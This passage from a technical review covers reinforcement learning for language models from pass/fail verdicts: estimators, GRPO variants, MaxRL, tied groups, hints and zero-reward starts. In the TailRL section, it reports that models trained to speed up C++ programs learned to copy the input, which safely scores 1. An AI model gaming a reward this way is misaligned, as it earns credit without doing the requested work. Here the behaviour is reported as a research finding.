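| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 |

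To find out why, they ran one of the models on a mixture, on its most probable token alone, and on its second most probable token alone. The predictions from the mixture were usually almost identical to those from the top token, and often completely different from those from the second. In mixtures they built with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, signs of both tokens appeared in the first few layers, but signs of the second faded in later layers. Soft thinking therefore behaved much like always taking the most probable token.

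This matters for relaxations because a model can take a mixture as input and still respond almost like a step function. If the output barely changes until another token has the largest share, the gradient with respect to the shares carries little information about the alternatives. Wu and colleagues didn't measure that gradient, and training on mixtures might change the response.

Adding Gumbel-Softmax noise to the mixtures raised accuracy above that of sampled tokens, again without training. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses the same noise to train a model on rewards. The model reasons in noisy mixtures and then writes its final answer in ordinary tokens, so a checker can mark it. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, explain how the gradient gets past the checker. The noisy score g of a token with probability p has a known log-density,

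−(g − log p) − e^(−(g − log p)),

which is smooth in p. SofT-GRPO stores the noisy scores from each attempt and applies the score-function estimator to them, making them more likely when the answer earned a good reward. The Gumbel noise supplies the random quantity that this estimator needs, and no slope passes through the verdict.

This training seems to improve the variety of a model's answers more than their accuracy. Koriagin and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way on five sets of mathematics problems. It got 61.4% right on a single attempt, against 61.3% after the same kind of training with ordinary tokens. It solved 85.2% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, against 82.4% with ordinary tokens.

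### REBAR and RELAX

A relaxation can also help when the final stage is a black box, as long as we use it only to cancel noise in an unbiased estimate. REBAR (Tucker and colleagues) and RELAX (Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues, *Backpropagation through the Void*, 2017) both do this. They start from the score-function estimate f(b)∇log p(b), where b is the hard choice and f(b) its loss. They then subtract a control variate, a similar estimate for a smooth function c, and add back its average, which backpropagation can estimate with little noise.

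Let z be the noisy scores that produced b, and let z̃ be a second set, redrawn from the noisy scores that would also have produced b. The estimate is

[f(b) − c(z̃)] ∇log p(b) + ∇c(z) − ∇c(z̃).

On average, every term that contains c cancels:

1. Let C(b) be the average of c(z̃) over all the noisy scores that lead to b. Then E[c(z)] = Σ_b p(b) C(b).
2. By the product rule, ∇E[c(z)] = E[C(b) ∇log p(b)] + E[∇C(b)].
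3. The right-hand side is the average of the two subtracted terms, and the left-hand side is the average of the added term ∇c(z). What remains is the average of f(b)∇log p(b), the true gradient.

This holds for any smooth c. When c(z̃) is close to f(b), the bracketed term is small and most of the estimate comes from the slopes of c. A poor choice of c can increase the estimate's variance, but it can't change the training objective.

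REBAR sets c to a multiple of the loss, computed on the Gumbel-Softmax sample. The loss must therefore be differentiable and accept mixtures, so REBAR can't be used with a compiler. The temperature now affects only the variance, so REBAR can adjust it during training to keep the variance low. Tucker and colleagues' image models usually trained faster and reached a better final result with REBAR than with the biased relaxation, though each step took about twice the computation.

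RELAX makes c a small neural network and trains it alongside the model. Since the average of the estimate ĝ doesn't depend on c, reducing the variance of ĝ is the same as reducing the average of ĝ², and each draw provides a gradient for doing so. RELAX uses the loss f only through its value f(b), which can be a verdict from a compiler or a person, and it needs only one verdict per sampled answer.

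A model that trains directly on the gradient of a learned verdict predictor can exploit the predictor's errors. In RELAX the same errors only add noise, since the real verdict corrects them on average. (Faults in the checker itself remain, because RELAX follows the checker's verdicts faithfully.)

Grathwohl and colleagues tested RELAX on small control tasks where the reward was a black box. It took 472 attempts on average to learn to balance a pole on a cart, compared with 1,152 for a standard policy-gradient method, and about 69,000 to learn to land a simulated spacecraft, compared with 162,000. These tasks offer only a few actions at each step, whereas a language model chooses among as many as 150,000 tokens. Applying RELAX directly to a language model would mean feeding c a noisy score for every token at every position in the answer.

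## Learning from sampled answers with policy gradients

Developers who train language models on correct-or-incorrect verdicts mostly apply the plain score-function estimator to the model's own sampled answers, without a learned control variate like RELAX's. They usually add a baseline computed from the verdicts on those same answers. This method, the policy gradient, needs backpropagation through the model but only verdicts from the checker.

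### One update

Davis and Recht describe the popular algorithms as versions of one procedure:

1. Pick a question x from the training set.
2. Sample M answers, y₁ to y_M, from the current model.
3. Submit each answer to the checker, and turn the verdicts into one advantage per answer, Z₁ to Z_M.
4. Change the model's weights by η · (1/M) Σᵢ Zᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y.

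In code, the loss for one question is:

```
answers    = sample(model, question, M)
verdicts   = [check(a) for a in answers]
advantages = stop_gradient(compute_advantages(verdicts))
loss       = -mean(advantages * log_prob(model, question, answers))
```

In the last line, backpropagation differentiates log π(yᵢ | x), which is smooth in the weights. It never differentiates the verdict, because the sampling and checking are already over and the advantages are constants. That is why *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) puts a stop-gradient around the advantages. If every advantage were 1, the last line would be the usual cross-entropy loss, computed on text the model wrote itself.

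Each advantage applies to a whole answer. A correct solution of several thousand tokens may contain a mistake that the model later corrected, and the update makes that mistake more likely along with everything else. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, identify this as a source of noise, since most of the tokens have no bearing on whether the answer is correct. Averaging over more answers reduces the noise, but generating answers takes a lot of compute. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model, they used 168 of their 256 GPUs to generate answers and the other 88 to update the weights.

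### Advantages for two correct answers in eight

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question and two are correct. REINFORCE without a baseline assigns an advantage of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each incorrect one.

The leave-one-out method sets each answer's baseline to the average verdict on the other seven. A correct answer gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, and an incorrect one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Leaving out the answer's own verdict keeps the estimate unbiased, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends the method for language models and credits it to Kool and colleagues (2019).

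GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the average of all eight verdicts, 0.25, from each verdict and then divides the result by their standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

| Method | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 | −0.25 |
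| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that Dr. GRPO's advantages are always (M − 1)/M times the leave-one-out advantages. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for this factor, so the two methods are the same in practice.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change the direction of the update for a single question, but it changes the relative influence of different questions in training. Let D be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers minus the average over the incorrect ones. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update is exactly σD, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts, and that without the division it is σ²D. Without the division, a group with one correct answer in eight has a multiplier of 0.11, against 0.25 for an evenly split group. With it, the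 multipliers are 0.33 and 0.5, so the harder question has more relative influence than it would without the division.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo a developer's decision to weight some questions more heavily. Doubling the reward on hard questions doubles both the numerator and the standard deviation, so the advantages don't change. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that, for binary rewards, GRPO cancels any such rescaling of a question's rewards.

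### From advantages to an objective

Algorithm designers usually justify their choice of advantage as a way to reduce noise. Davis and Recht prove that this choice also determines what training maximises. Suppose an answer's advantage depends on whether it is correct and on s, the number of correct answers among the other M − 1. The advantage is b_s if the answer is correct and a_s if it is not.

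1. Hold s fixed. The other answers are independent of this one, so the log-derivative identity gives the average of Z∇log π(y | x) as Σ_y Z(y)∇π(y | x).
2. The probabilities of the correct answers add up to the pass rate p, so they contribute b_s∇p. The incorrect answers contribute a_s∇(1 − p), which is −a_s∇p. The total is (b_s − a_s)∇p.
3. Now let s vary. Averaging over it gives κ(p)∇p, where κ(p) = Σ_s (b_s − a_s)P(s), and P(s) is the probability that exactly s of the other M − 1 answers are correct.
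4. By the chain rule, κ(p)∇p is the gradient of h(p), where h is a function whose derivative is κ.

Training therefore climbs the average of h(p) over the questions, and κ(p) is the emphasis it places on a small improvement in a question's pass rate. The formula gives a different h for different methods:

- **REINFORCE** has b_s − a_s = 1 for every s, so h(p) = p. The leave-one-out baseline subtracts the same amount from b_s and a_s, so it has the same objective.
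- **Rejection sampling** discards the incorrect answers and averages the gradients of the correct ones. This means b_s = M/(s + 1) and a_s = 0, and the sum works out to κ(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p. As M grows, this approaches 1/p, the derivative of log p.
- **GRPO** divides by a standard deviation that approaches √(p(1 − p)) in large groups. The emphasis approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p.

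With eight answers per question, the emphasis is quite far from these limits:

| Method | Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | between the two above | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Rejection sampling, very large groups | log p | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Rejection sampling, groups of 8 | close to log p only for larger p | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

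At p = 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and neither GRPO nor rejection sampling makes an update from them. The arcsine and the logarithm therefore poorly describe training with small groups on very hard questions. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO needs 11 answers to reach 95% of its large-group gradient on a question with a 50% pass rate, but 69 when the pass rate is 5%.

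∇p is small when p is small, so an emphasis of 100 doesn't make hard questions dominate training. Decugis and colleagues write ∇p as p(1 − p) times the difference between the average gradients for correct and incorrect answers. Multiplying the factor p(1 − p) by the large-group emphasis gives p(1 − p) for REINFORCE, √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and 1 − p for the logarithm. If the difference between the average gradients is about the same size on both questions, REINFORCE moves the model about 1/25 as much on a question with a 1% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate. The logarithmic objective moves it about twice as much on the 1% question as on the 50% one.

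GRPO emphasizes very easy questions as much as very hard ones. With large groups, its emphasis is 10 at p = 0.99, the same as at p = 0.01, whereas the logarithm's is 1.01 at p = 0.99. Bay and Yearick estimated the effect from an 8-billion-parameter model's pass rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without GRPO's division by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The simulated model had a separate parameter for each question, so practice on one question couldn't help with another.

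### Maximum likelihood from verdicts

Supervised training maximises the log-probability of the correct answer. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training on verdicts should likewise maximise log p, and they derive a series of objectives that approach it. They start from the expansion

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k sampled answers all fail, which is 1 − pass@k, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of them succeeds. The gradient is therefore

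∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

REINFORCE keeps only the first term. The kth term adds (1 − p)^(k−1) to the emphasis, so at p = 0.5 the first eight terms supply almost all of the total of 2, while at p = 0.01 they supply 7.7 of the total of 100.

Their method, MaxRL, adds up the gradients of the correct answers and divides by the number of successes, K, whereas REINFORCE divides by the number of samples, N. MaxRL is the same estimator as rejection sampling in the table. Tajwar and colleagues prove that its average equals the first N terms of the series. Extra samples only reduce noise in REINFORCE, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p.

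To reduce noise, MaxRL also subtracts the average gradient over all N answers. An answer with verdict r then has advantage (r − K/N)/(K/N). If two of eight answers are correct, the advantage is 3 for each correct answer and −1 for each incorrect one. In code, MaxRL divides by the mean verdict, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. MaxRL skips groups with no correct answers, which reduces the number of terms in the series from N to N − 1.

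The clearest test used ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, because cross-entropy training is also possible there for comparison. The classifier sampled a label and received a reward of 1 if it was right. With 1,000 classes, random guesses rarely earn a reward. REINFORCE made almost no progress even with many samples per image, while MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training as the number of samples grew. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports a similar test with another method that approximates maximum likelihood. REINFORCE stalled again, and GRPO did better but stayed well behind cross-entropy.

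Tajwar and colleagues then tested tasks with no differentiable alternative. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on a million small mazes, with 4 to 128 attempts per maze. Leave-one-out training with 128 attempts did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, a 360-million-parameter model learned faster at first with the older methods, but they peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

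They also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 sampled answers per problem and 1,000 updates. On four test sets, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. In seven of eight comparisons, it also raised the success rate over many attempts above the untrained model's, whereas GRPO often lowered it. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same success rate.

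### Whether one emphasis is best

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the pass rate p itself. On a single question, every increasing h is highest where p is highest. With many questions, a model flexible enough to reach p = 1 on all of them maximises every such h at once. They liken the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between cross-entropy and hinge loss, where the better option depends on the task.

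This argument is about the best possible endpoint, and real training stops long before it. On ImageNet, REINFORCE and cross-entropy had the same ideal endpoint, a classifier that is always right, but REINFORCE never got near it. Davis and Recht acknowledge that h may affect the course of training and say its practical effects with many questions are hard to guess.

Noise is a reason not to emphasise hard questions too strongly. If one answer in eight is correct, MaxRL (before it subtracts the average) uses that answer's gradient at full size, while REINFORCE scales it down to an eighth. The variance grows with the square of this scale. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies the emphasis p^(−γ), which gives REINFORCE at γ = 0 and maximum likelihood at γ = 1. The best γ depends on the noise, on how the developer will measure success, and on how easily each question's pass rate changes. Zheng concludes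 that there is no general reason to expect γ = 1 to be best, although the argument is theoretical and illustrated with stylised examples.

Results beyond the original paper are mixed. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), a model trained with REINFORCE solved 24.81% of mathematics problems on a single attempt and one trained with MaxRL solved 23.99%, but the MaxRL model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts.

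Decugis and colleagues compared many formulas for the advantage on programming tasks. One of them multiplies Dr. GRPO's advantages by the share of incorrect answers in the group, so the update is largest at a pass rate of one third instead of one half.

| Model and test | Dr. GRPO | With more emphasis on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, programming, 1 attempt | 37.4% | 40.3% |
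| 7 billion, programming, 100 attempts | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| 32 billion, programming, 1 attempt | 62.0% | 61.2% |
| 32 billion, programming, 100 attempts | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| 32 billion, AIME 2024 mathematics, 1 attempt | 58.4% | 41.2% |

The extra emphasis helped the smaller model, made little difference to the larger one on programming, and considerably hurt performance on competition mathematics, which wasn't part of this training. Decugis and colleagues conclude that no fixed emphasis is right throughout training, because pass rates rise as the model learns. Their method, FADE, adjusts the emphasis to the current average pass rate. It beat Dr. GRPO on all four programming comparisons, scoring 40.7% and 68.2% with the smaller model and 63.1% and 85.3% with the larger.

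The baseline can matter more than the objective. REINFORCE without a baseline has the same objective as Dr. GRPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it reached only 29.4% on single attempts, 8 points lower than with Dr. GRPO. That gap is larger than the gain from changing the emphasis.

### Training only on successful answers

Rejection sampling is also common as a separate stage of training. Developers generate a large number of answers, discard those that the checker rejects, and fine-tune the model on the rest with cross-entropy. The first step of this fine-tuning follows the gradient of log p, because

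∇log p = Σ ∇π(y | x)/p = Σ (π(y | x)/p) ∇log π(y | x),

where both sums run over the correct answers. The last expression is the average of ∇log π over correct answers. To estimate it without bias, Davis and Recht suggest sampling until a chosen number of correct answers has arrived. This takes 1/p samples per success on average, or 100 at p = 0.01.

Later fine-tuning steps still use answers from the old model, so they imitate its successes instead of following the gradient at the current weights. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses what perfect imitation would produce. If the checker always gives the same verdict to the same answer, the result is the old model restricted to its correct answers. A real model falls short of this because it learns from a limited number of answers and has to generalise to new questions.

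Imitating successes perfectly may achieve little when luck affects the result. In Russo's example, an agent chooses equally often between an option that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. The better option accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so imitating them raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better option would give 50.5%, so imitation closes only 1% of the gap. A language model would learn similarly little from a checker whose verdicts are mostly random. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, and that it fails only when it hardly changes the model. A developer can measure that change without generating new answers.

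Ignoring incorrect answers can also make a model's answers too similar. Decugis and colleagues found that correct answers resembled each other more than incorrect ones did in the model's internal representations. Only raising the probability of correct answers therefore kept moving the model towards the same few solutions, while lowering the probability of incorrect ones counteracted this. Too much weight on incorrect answers also did damage, because lowering one token's probability raises the probability of the others, good or bad.

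A copy of the model can learn from all the answers without any verdicts, if the model that wrote them was using the verdicts to improve. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every answer from a 1,000-step MaxRL run. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on all of them, right and wrong, with cross-entropy and in the original order. On four test sets, the copy's scores differed from the original's by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on average. When they reversed the order, the copy's score on one mathematics test rose from 57% to 70% in 100 updates and then fell back to 57%. The original model's answers had improved over its run, and the copy learned to imitate whichever version of that model had written the answers it was training on.

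Repeating the original MaxRL updates on the saved answers and their verdicts went much worse, and the copy's score fell almost to zero by step 100. Sheng and colleagues trace this to the baseline. Its contribution averages to zero only when the answers come from the current model. Once small numerical differences separate the copy from the model that generated the answers, the baseline widens the gap with each update.

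Policy gradients therefore need fresh answers or a correction for old ones. A common correction, used in the PPO algorithm, multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. PPO stops updating a token once this ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update, for example above 1.2 for a token in a correct answer. Decugis and colleagues used this rule in their programming runs, with answers up to 30 updates old.

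### Graded rewards

The basic score-function estimator works with any numerical reward, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes, but MaxRL assumes verdicts of 0 or 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it by treating a graded reward as a collection of pass-or-fail tests. For each threshold τ between 0 and 1, an answer passes if its reward exceeds τ. The objective, TailRL, is the average over all thresholds of

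log P(reward > τ).

If rewards are only ever 0 or 1, every threshold gives the same test and the objective is log p again.

To estimate the gradient, TailRL splits one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the sampled answers whose rewards exceed it. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Three answers share the credit for thresholds below 0.2, two share it between 0.2 and 0.5, and the best answer gets all of it above 0.5. The four answers receive total credits of 0, 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72. Splitting credit in proportion to reward would give them 0, 0.12, 0.29 and 0.59, so TailRL gives the best answer a larger share.

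Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that rewrites slow C++ programs. An incorrect program scored 0, and a correct one scored its speed relative to the original. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Under both GRPO and leave-one-out training, the model learned to copy the input, which safely scores 1. More than 98% of its programs were then correct, but its average reward stayed just below 1.

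TailRL produced fewer correct programs but had the highest average reward, 2.92, even though leave-one-out training is designed to maximise average reward. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 rewrites was on average 7.7 times faster than the original, while the other two methods produced no speed-up.

A graded reward isn't always better than a binary one, though. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewarding the share of tests passed with rewarding only programs that pass every test. With leave-one-out training, the model's success rate on a single attempt was 40.8% with the graded reward and 41.0% with the binary reward. With 16 attempts, the figures were 57.1% and 58.8%. GRPO learned faster at first with the graded reward, but the advantage did not last. A program that passes most of the tests may need a completely different approach to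 pass them all, so partial credit can reward changes that don't bring the model closer to a correct program.

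## When every sampled answer gets the same verdict

Policy gradients depend on differences between verdicts on the same question. If a model answers a question eight times and every answer is wrong, the average verdict is 0, and so is each verdict minus that average. If all eight are right, the average is 1 and the differences are again 0. Such a group, called a tied group, produces no update under GRPO, Dr. GRPO or the leave-one-out method. Sampling was meant to remove the zero gradient, but the gradient is still zero for these questions, even though the developer has already generated and checked the answers.

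Many training set-ups also penalise the model for moving away from its original version. Xin (2026) points out in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that this penalty still has a gradient when all the advantages are zero. But that gradient only pulls the model back towards where it started.

### How often groups tie

If a question has pass rate p and the model samples G answers independently, all of them are right with probability p^G and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a mixed group is therefore

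1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.06 |

The formula is symmetric, so a question with a 99% pass rate gets the same verdict on every answer as often as one with a 1% pass rate. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that for very hard questions the probability of a mixed group is roughly Gp, so doubling the group size about doubles it. At p = 0.001, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

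A model may be able to answer a question even when every sampled answer in a group is wrong. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a question with a 5% pass rate. At that rate, eight attempts all fail about two-thirds of the time, but 256 attempts almost always include a success.

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), Nie, Wu and colleagues measured ties while training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with four answers per problem. In one run of 200 updates, 55% of the 800 groups were all wrong and 14% were all right, so 69% tied. Before this training, the model got about 25% of the problems right. If every problem had that pass rate, only 32% of groups would tie.

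The measured rate is higher because problems differ in difficulty. If half the problems had a pass rate of 0 and the other half a pass rate of 1, the average pass rate would be 0.5 and every group would tie. More generally, p^G + (1 − p)^G is convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality its average over many problems is at least its value at the average pass rate.

Xin found a similar rate in a much larger sample of 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was not being trained. In 65% to 67% of the groups, depending on how strict the checker was, all eight answers got the same verdict. If all the questions had been equally hard, this would have happened in about 10% of the groups.

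### A fixed baseline

The simplest way to get an update from a tied group is to stop comparing its answers with each other. Nie and colleagues use the sign advantage, 2r − 1, where r is the verdict. A correct answer always gets +1 and an incorrect one −1, which amounts to a fixed baseline of one half. They show what the all-wrong groups then contribute:

1. Every answer in the group has advantage −1, so the update is minus the average of ∇log π over those answers.
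2. The expected value of ∇log π for a wrong answer is ∇log(1 − p), which equals −∇p/(1 − p). The update is therefore ∇p/(1 − p) on average.
3. All-wrong groups occur with probability (1 − p)^G, so together they contribute (1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p.
4. This is 1/G times the gradient of 1 − (1 − p)^G, which is pass@G.

Updates from failures alone therefore raise pass@G on average. On a single question, the usual baselines push in the same average direction. The leave-one-out update also averages to ∇p, all of it from mixed groups, and the sign advantage gives 2∇p. The methods differ in step size and noise, which can matter a lot in a short run. With four groups per update and 69% of groups tied, nearly a quarter of updates would contain no mixed group.

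The experiments compared the sign advantage with GRPO's usual advantages, which include division by the standard deviation. MATH-500 is a harder set of competition problems.

| Test | Answers per question | GRPO advantages | Sign advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K | 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 32.3% | 29.3% |

The 45-point gap in the top row is an average over seven runs per method, and the worst sign run beat the best GRPO run. But the gap probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. The untrained model scored 25.5% on this test, but it got 81.4% right on a single attempt in a separate check on 200 GSM8K questions, which allowed sampled answers of up to 512 tokens. The training runs in the top row cut answers off at 256 tokens, so much of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer within the limit and in the expected format.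 In the separate check, GRPO training raised single-attempt accuracy to 85.3% and sign training to 93.2%.

The sign advantage also did nothing for a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model, which scored 17.4% before and after training.

### Larger groups and resampling

Using larger groups requires no change to the algorithm. In the GSM8K experiment, going from four answers to eight helped GRPO more than switching to sign advantages did, although the runs with eight answers also used a shorter length limit and a different batch setting. The compute required grows in proportion to the group size, and the approach depends on the pass rate p already being high enough. With eight answers, the model has a good chance of at least one success at p = 0.2 but hardly any at p = 0.001.

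Dynamic sampling, introduced with the DAPO algorithm, discards groups whose answers all get the same verdict and keeps generating until the batch contains only mixed groups. If a developer resamples the same question until a group is mixed, the expected number of groups is one divided by the probability that a group is mixed. With eight answers per group and a probability p that each answer is correct, that is about 3 groups at p = 0.05, 13 at p = 0.01 and 125 (roughly 1,000 answers) at p = 0.001.

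Retrying also changes what training maximises. The leave-one-out update averages to ∇p over all groups, so its average over mixed groups alone is ∇p divided by the probability of a mixed group. For small p this is about ∇p/(Gp), which is proportional to the gradient of log p, so retrying gives hard questions roughly the emphasis of maximum likelihood. Replacing a tied question with a different one takes less compute and avoids this change, but then very hard questions almost never contribute. Nie and colleagues did not test dynamic sampling against the sign advantage, so their results don't show which uses compute better.

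### Hints

A hint can raise the pass rate on a hard question enough to produce a mixed group, but the model has to answer without hints afterwards. A hint such as "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests something the model might have tried anyway, whereas a hint that gives the factors does the important step for it.

Xia and colleagues measure this difference with hint reliance. For an answer y to question q with hint h, it is

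log π(y | q, h) − log π(y | q),

the amount by which the hint raises the answer's log-probability. Let ρ be the average reliance over correct hinted answers, and let p_h be the pass rate with the hint. Then ρ equals log(p_h/p) plus a term that is never negative, so the pass rate without the hint satisfies

p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ).

If half the hinted answers are correct and ρ = 3, the model must already get the unhinted question right at least 2.5% of the time. At ρ = 10, this minimum falls to 0.002%.

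Their method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints. For each all-wrong group, the hint writer receives the question, one failed answer and a reference solution, and writes four hints. Its reward is higher if the hinted answers have mixed verdicts and if the correct ones rely little on the hint. (The reward divides reliance by answer length, so the bound doesn't apply directly to the quantity used in training.) The main model then trains on the best hinted group.

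On six mathematics tests taken without hints, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 24.6% after HiLL and 21.9% after GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2% and 41.1%. When the hint writer's reward ignored reliance, HiLL's averages fell to 23.7% for the smaller model and 42.7% for the larger. Each HiLL training step took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step for the smaller model and 2.6 times as long for the larger, which needed fewer hints because it failed less often. HiLL also requires a reference solution to every question, which is far more information than a verdict.

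### Starting from zero

A model that never succeeds can't learn the task from verdicts on that task alone. The sign advantage still changes its weights, but only to make the sampled wrong answers less likely, and a proof or a program can go wrong in too many ways for that to help much. Even if p is slightly above zero, ∇p is tiny compared with the noise in the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model and every answer in every group was wrong.

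In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) created this situation deliberately. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a description of a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a given end. The model never succeeded. They then trained it with four methods, three of which other researchers had designed for rare rewards, and its success rate stayed at zero.

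Two of the four methods grade individual reasoning steps by completing the answer several times from each step and checking whether the success rate changes. Those completions all failed too, so the step grades were zero. When a stronger model wrote the completions, 50–60% of the step grades became nonzero, but the trained model's answers degenerated into repeated characters. All four methods worked on a small version of the task, with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

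Changing the training questions worked, although changing the algorithm had not. The runs below all used Dr. GRPO, with equal shares of each kind of graph.

| Easier graphs added to the training set | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | learned |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | not learned |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | not learned |
| all three kinds | learned |

When trained on graphs with two branches, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. When the branches had two nodes each, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. The graphs with five branches of five nodes required the same search procedure as the hard ones, and a model trained on them alone solved about 65% of the hard graphs. Easier questions therefore help if the model can apply what it learns from them to the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend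 mixing in questions of every available difficulty, since the right difficulty is hard to identify in advance. Their evidence comes from one model and one artificial task.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit instead. They wrote programming puzzles in a new language based on an old computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle of one type in 128 attempts, and GRPO with correct-or-incorrect rewards made no progress. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model began to improve, but it levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test.

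They then trained this partly trained model on the correct-or-incorrect reward again. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, and then the rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Each step used 768 answers, so a success rate of one in a thousand would have produced a correct program on most steps. The partial credit therefore only had to raise the success rate slightly above zero.

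It doesn't always do so. On a harder type of puzzle, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, but no program was fully correct. Practice on easier puzzles was also an unreliable substitute. One intermediate type led to near-complete success on the target puzzles, but another of similar difficulty did not, apparently because it required a different kind of reasoning.

Partial credit matters less when the model already succeeds sometimes. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, models trained using GRPO with pass-rate rewards solved nearly the same training tasks as models trained with correct-or-incorrect rewards, and their outcomes differed on only 97 tasks.

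### When every answer is right

When every sampled answer is correct, the model has no mistakes to fix, but the reward also does nothing to keep its answers varied. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) considers a model that gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and spreads the other 50% over two wrong ones. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling gives the filtered model, with probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. It has a pass rate of 1, but so does a model that always gives the first answer, as does any other mixture of the three. All of these models have the same expected reward, so a policy gradient does not favor the more varied ones.

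The usual safeguard is the penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

pass rate − β · KL(π ‖ a),

where a is the original model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ a) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/a(y)), measures how far π has moved from a. The best possible model multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales. Correct answers keep their relative proportions, and as β shrinks towards zero the result approaches the filtered model.

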